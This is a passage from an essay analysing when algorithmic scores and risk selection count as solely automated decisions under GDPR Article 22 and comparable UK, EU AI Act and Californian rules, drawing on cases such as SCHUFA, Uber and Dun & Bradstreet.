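The judges described the score's influence in three ways: the lender "draws strongly" on it, it plays a "determining role", and a low score leads to refusal in almost all cases. Some of these descriptions are harder to meet than others, and the judges did not say which one is the minimum for a score to count as a decision.

The Polish job centres would have been an easy case, since clerks changed the computer's result less than 1% of the time. Allegheny County is outside the EU, but a case like it would be harder to decide. Supervisors there declined to investigate 21% of the children whose scores made an investigation "mandatory". A court could fairly say that they drew strongly on the score, but not that they followed it in almost all cases.

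The finding about the banks is also an agreement rate, so it does not show that the banks were following the score. A bank that studied each applicant's payslips might have refused most of the same people without it. In Kentucky, judges overrode the bail recommendation about two times in three, yet it still changed many of their decisions. The SCHUFA test would probably miss that kind of influence. A test that required proof of what the bank would have done without the score would be more accurate, but almost no applicant could provide that proof.

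According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about what lenders did with it. The same score could therefore be a decision when SCHUFA sends it to a bank that always follows it, but only information when the bank gives it little weight. SCHUFA cannot tell which applies by examining its own software.

An applicant has even less information. Çapkurt (2025) observes in *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering* that people and judges will struggle to establish a breach if organisations do not disclose how a score affects the person who receives it. A refused applicant sees only their own refusal, while the bank has the records of thousands. Those records, if someone can obtain them, are better evidence than a decision-maker's own account of a single case, which the court accepted in *State v. Loomis*.

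### Is being investigated a significant effect?

A low credit score leads to a refusal, but a risk score at a tax or benefits office usually leads only to a check. The Dutch government needed to know whether SCHUFA covered these risk scores, because Dutch law has no general exception for government decisions based on profiling. Its lawyers advised in March 2024 that selecting someone for an extra check was probably a solely automated decision with a significant effect. Çapkurt explains that no sector had a specific law authorising such decisions, so much of the government's risk profiling might have been unlawful.

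The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, disagreed seven months later. Its *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024) accepts that the software makes a "decision" when it picks out a tax return for checking, but says an ordinary check does not normally affect the taxpayer significantly. Answering questions takes time, and the check may uncover a mistake, but anyone who files a return can expect that.

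The regulator's answer changes if selection has further consequences. The effect may well be significant if selection in one year leads to full checks in every later year, if the office automatically shares the risk label with other agencies, or if an unannounced home visit follows automatically from the score. An office may use the tool without a specific law if an official who understands how the selection works decides whether anything should happen to the person. The office must also check for discrimination before and during use, and tell people about the selection by the time it announces its final decision.

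The childcare benefit model illustrates the distinction. Being selected for a check might not have counted as a significant effect, but selection also delayed payments on new claims, which harmed parents before anyone looked at the file. By the regulator's reasoning, that delay could make the selection itself a prohibited decision, however good the later review was.

Çapkurt thinks the regulator chose the wrong threshold. Everyone who applies for a benefit must expect the office to check facts, but an algorithm alone should not determine whether it checks a particular person. If it does, Çapkurt argues, the choice to investigate is probably a solely automated decision. Çapkurt also objects to the emphasis on what the official knows about the software, since Article 22 contains no requirement about that knowledge. An official could understand the selection rule perfectly and still order a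 home visit solely because of the score.

The second objection is convincing, although an official who knows why the software picked a file is better placed to reject its choice. The first is harder to judge, because the word "significant" has to exclude some effects, and it seems reasonable to exclude the effect of a letter asking for a payslip.

Amsterdam tested a procedure that Çapkurt thinks probably falls outside the ban. Between April and August 2023, the city ran 1,582 welfare applications through an algorithm called Slimme Check ("Smart Check"), which marked 408 as worth investigating. Staff then went through a checklist of six questions about things such as the applicant's income and the three data points that had most influenced the score. They could decide that no investigation was needed. The application form told applicants about the algorithm and let them opt out, though nobody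 did. The city found the algorithm chose cases more effectively than the manual process, but stopped using it because the city could not rule out bias.

The checklist gave staff a reason to look beyond the score, but it does not prove that they did. The best evidence would be how many of the 408 applications they released without further investigation, and whether the reasons in the files went beyond ticking boxes.

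Many Dutch agencies have not examined this. Drouen, Ridderbos-Hovingh and colleagues (2025), in *Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties*, sent a questionnaire to 86 public bodies, received 36 complete answers and held group interviews with 11 organisations. Many of those organisations said that selection had no effect on how staff judged a file, but the researchers did not test this claim. Some agencies were still working out which selection tools they had.

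In August 2025 the regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, urged the tax authority to produce a plan for testing its tools against Article 22 and the ban on discrimination. Its letter, *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (2025), set a deadline of 1 December. The government adopted the regulator's 2024 advice but acknowledged in answers published by the Tweede Kamer (2025) that the standards for automated risk selection were not yet settled.

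### Uber's reviewers and the right to an explanation

Eight months before SCHUFA, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had examined what human reviewers did. According to the case summary in WageIndicator's *April 2023*, Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts because it believed they had committed fraud, and the drivers lost their income from the app. They wanted to know how Uber had reached that conclusion. Uber replied that its staff had reviewed the cases and that the decisions were therefore not automated.

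The court rejected that defence in April 2023. Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers, quotes the court's finding that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act". BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* explains that a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result. The court found that Uber had wrongly refused information to three of the four drivers, but that the fourth had not shown enough to succeed.

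Uber could not withhold everything by citing trade secrets. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* records a further ruling against the company in October 2023. The drivers had won a right to information, which might help them contest the fraud finding but did not by itself restore their accounts.

In a linked ruling about the taxi app Ola, the same court considered how automated decisions affected drivers' work and pay. The Dutch regulator infers from the two cases that small financial consequences can be significant if they keep recurring, and that courts should consider how a type of decision can affect people, even if the outcome for a particular person was good.

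In February 2025, the CJEU ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) on how much a company must explain about an automated assessment. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because such an assessment found that she was not creditworthy enough. The court held that she was entitled to a clear explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complicated formula would not meet that requirement, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might.

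If the company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests. SCHUFA had made that decision itself when it refused OQ's request.

An explanation of this kind is most useful when the facts are in dispute. If a company tells an applicant that an unpaid bill from 2022 decided the outcome, the applicant can show the receipt. An accurate explanation would have helped the Dutch parents less, because it would only have restated the all-or-nothing reading of the law that they needed a court to reject.

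### Proposed changes to Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU technology laws. The new Article 22 would list the circumstances in which automated decisions are allowed. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would abandon the ban with limited exceptions. The proposal would also let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.

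National governments were less enthusiastic about weakening Article 22. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII*, dated 20 February 2026, set out changes for them to discuss. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft compromise dropped the proposal to weaken Article 22. That draft was a negotiating position. Article 22 will change only if the European Parliament and the Council agree on a final text.

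### The UK's replacement for Article 22

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since replaced Article 22. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing whether human involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling.

The Act allows most solely automated decisions, provided that the organisation tells people about them and lets them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive information, such as data about health or ethnicity. Organisations therefore have less reason than in the EU to add a token human review, because they may still be allowed to make a decision after admitting that it is automated. They can still avoid having to provide the safeguards, however,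 by claiming that a clerk was meaningfully involved.

The ICO's draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), makes that claim harder to defend. Under the guidance, a reviewer should understand the system's logic and limits, consider the relevant data and have authority to change the result. The review must happen before the decision affects the person. Checking a random sample is not enough, because nobody reviews the remaining cases. A person who only designed the system does not count as a reviewer.

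The ICO's draft may leave a gap where it says that software does not necessarily make a decision if it only applies a simple rule that a person has already set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. This could matter to the pending complaint about IPIC, whose rules Home Office staff write themselves. It could also exclude some of the most harmful systems, such as Robodebt, which produced unlawful debts by applying a simple averaging rule set by people. But the draft lists decisions about benefits and tax among those with legal effects, so a court might well refuse to apply the shop example to a government debt.

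In the impact assessment published with the draft, the ICO says it has found evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently (ICO, 2026).

The draft will also inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. Regulations requiring this code came into force on 12 May 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026).

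### Separate rules for police and intelligence data

The GDPR does not cover police work on crime. A 2016 EU directive restricts solely automated decisions by police, but only if they have an adverse legal effect on the person or significantly affect them. If officers almost always made an arrest after a face match, the match would raise much the same question as SCHUFA's score, although the CJEU's judgment interprets only the GDPR.

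British police have their own version of the new rules, fully in force since 5 February 2026 according to the amended text in *Automated individual decision-making* (2018). The police version covers only decisions with adverse effects. Police may withhold the usual safeguards if they need to, for example to avoid obstructing an investigation, but someone must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement.

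That reconsideration can come after the harm. Detective Oliver realised that police had the wrong woman as soon as she saw Porcha Woodruff, but Woodruff still went to jail. A later review helps only if the reviewer can release the person or quickly reach someone who can.

The threshold is much lower for Britain's intelligence services, whose decisions fall outside the rules on automated decisions if the process includes "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". The officer does not have to use that opportunity, so an "accept" button could be enough even if the officer never reads the recommendation.

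### The EU AI Act and California

The EU's AI Act regulates high-risk systems even when a person makes the final decision. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard its output and remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Awareness helps only modestly, because a caseworker with four minutes for each file will still struggle to check the output.

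Article 14 sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. But EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement if they consider it disproportionate in policing, migration, border control or asylum, where a false match can lead to arrest or detention.

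Two people comparing the same pictures can also make the same mistake, as the three who handled Woodruff's match in Detroit did.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment to the Act postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as public benefits and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. EU governments confirmed a deal on the amendment on 13 May (Digital Watch, *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*), and Parliament adopted its position on 16 June (Digital Policy Alert, *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement*).

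California's privacy regulator has written rules for businesses that use automated technology in significant decisions, such as those about jobs, housing and loans. The main duties begin in January 2027. The rules apply if the technology replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. A person counts as involved in the decision only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision.

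An earlier draft would also have covered technology whose output was a key factor in a human decision. That was closer to the SCHUFA test, but the regulator dropped it after businesses objected to its breadth. The final rules do not cover government agencies, so a Californian benefits office could use technology in ways that the rules would restrict for a bank.

The differences are easiest to see with one invented clerk, who has the power to reject recommendations but approves every one within seconds.

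| Rules | What matters | Would they cover the clerk's decisions? |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 22 after SCHUFA | How strongly the output determines a significant result | Probably |
| UK, general | Whether human involvement is meaningful | Probably |
| UK, police | The same, but only for adverse effects | Probably, if the result harms the person |
| UK, intelligence services | Whether a person has an opportunity to intervene | No |
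| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Whether the system is high-risk | Yes, if it is, once the duties apply |
| California | Whether a person analyses the output and can change the decision | Yes, for a significant decision by a business the rules cover |

### Objections to broad and narrow tests

A broad test could make it harder to use software that directs checks to the files most likely to contain errors. Suppose a tax office receives 100,000 returns, of which 5% contain errors, and can check 2,000. If it chooses at random, it will find about 100 errors and bother 1,900 people whose returns were correct. If it uses a tool and 30% of the returns selected contain errors, it will find 600 and bother 1,400. A court that treated every selection as a prohibited decision would push the office towards choosing at random until parliament authorised the tool by law.

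This is a good argument for permitting selection, but not for ignoring its consequences. The tax office can keep its tool and still pay people on time while it checks their files, delete old risk labels, and have an official decide whether a home visit is justified. Most of the burden would then fall on practices that harm people before anyone has considered their case.

A narrow test has the opposite problem, because an organisation can avoid the duties that apply to automated decisions by adding a reviewer who changes nothing. The applicant then gets the same result with less explanation. The Uber ruling and the ICO's draft both try to prevent this by examining the reviewer's work. But an organisation can respond with longer forms and a training certificate, and an outsider would struggle to tell whether the reviews had improved. Occasionally testing reviewers with deliberately wrong recommendations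 would give better evidence.

Whichever test a court uses, it must decide separately who pays for a mistake. The GDPR lets people claim compensation for damage caused by a breach, but a wrong decision is not necessarily a breach of Article 22. An applicant has no claim under Article 22 if a reviewer considers the case carefully but gets it wrong, or correctly applies a rule that a court later rejects, as Dutch benefits staff did for years. If the review was a sham, the applicant may have a claim, but must prove that the breach caused a loss. If one company produces the score and another acts on it, each can blame the other for that loss.
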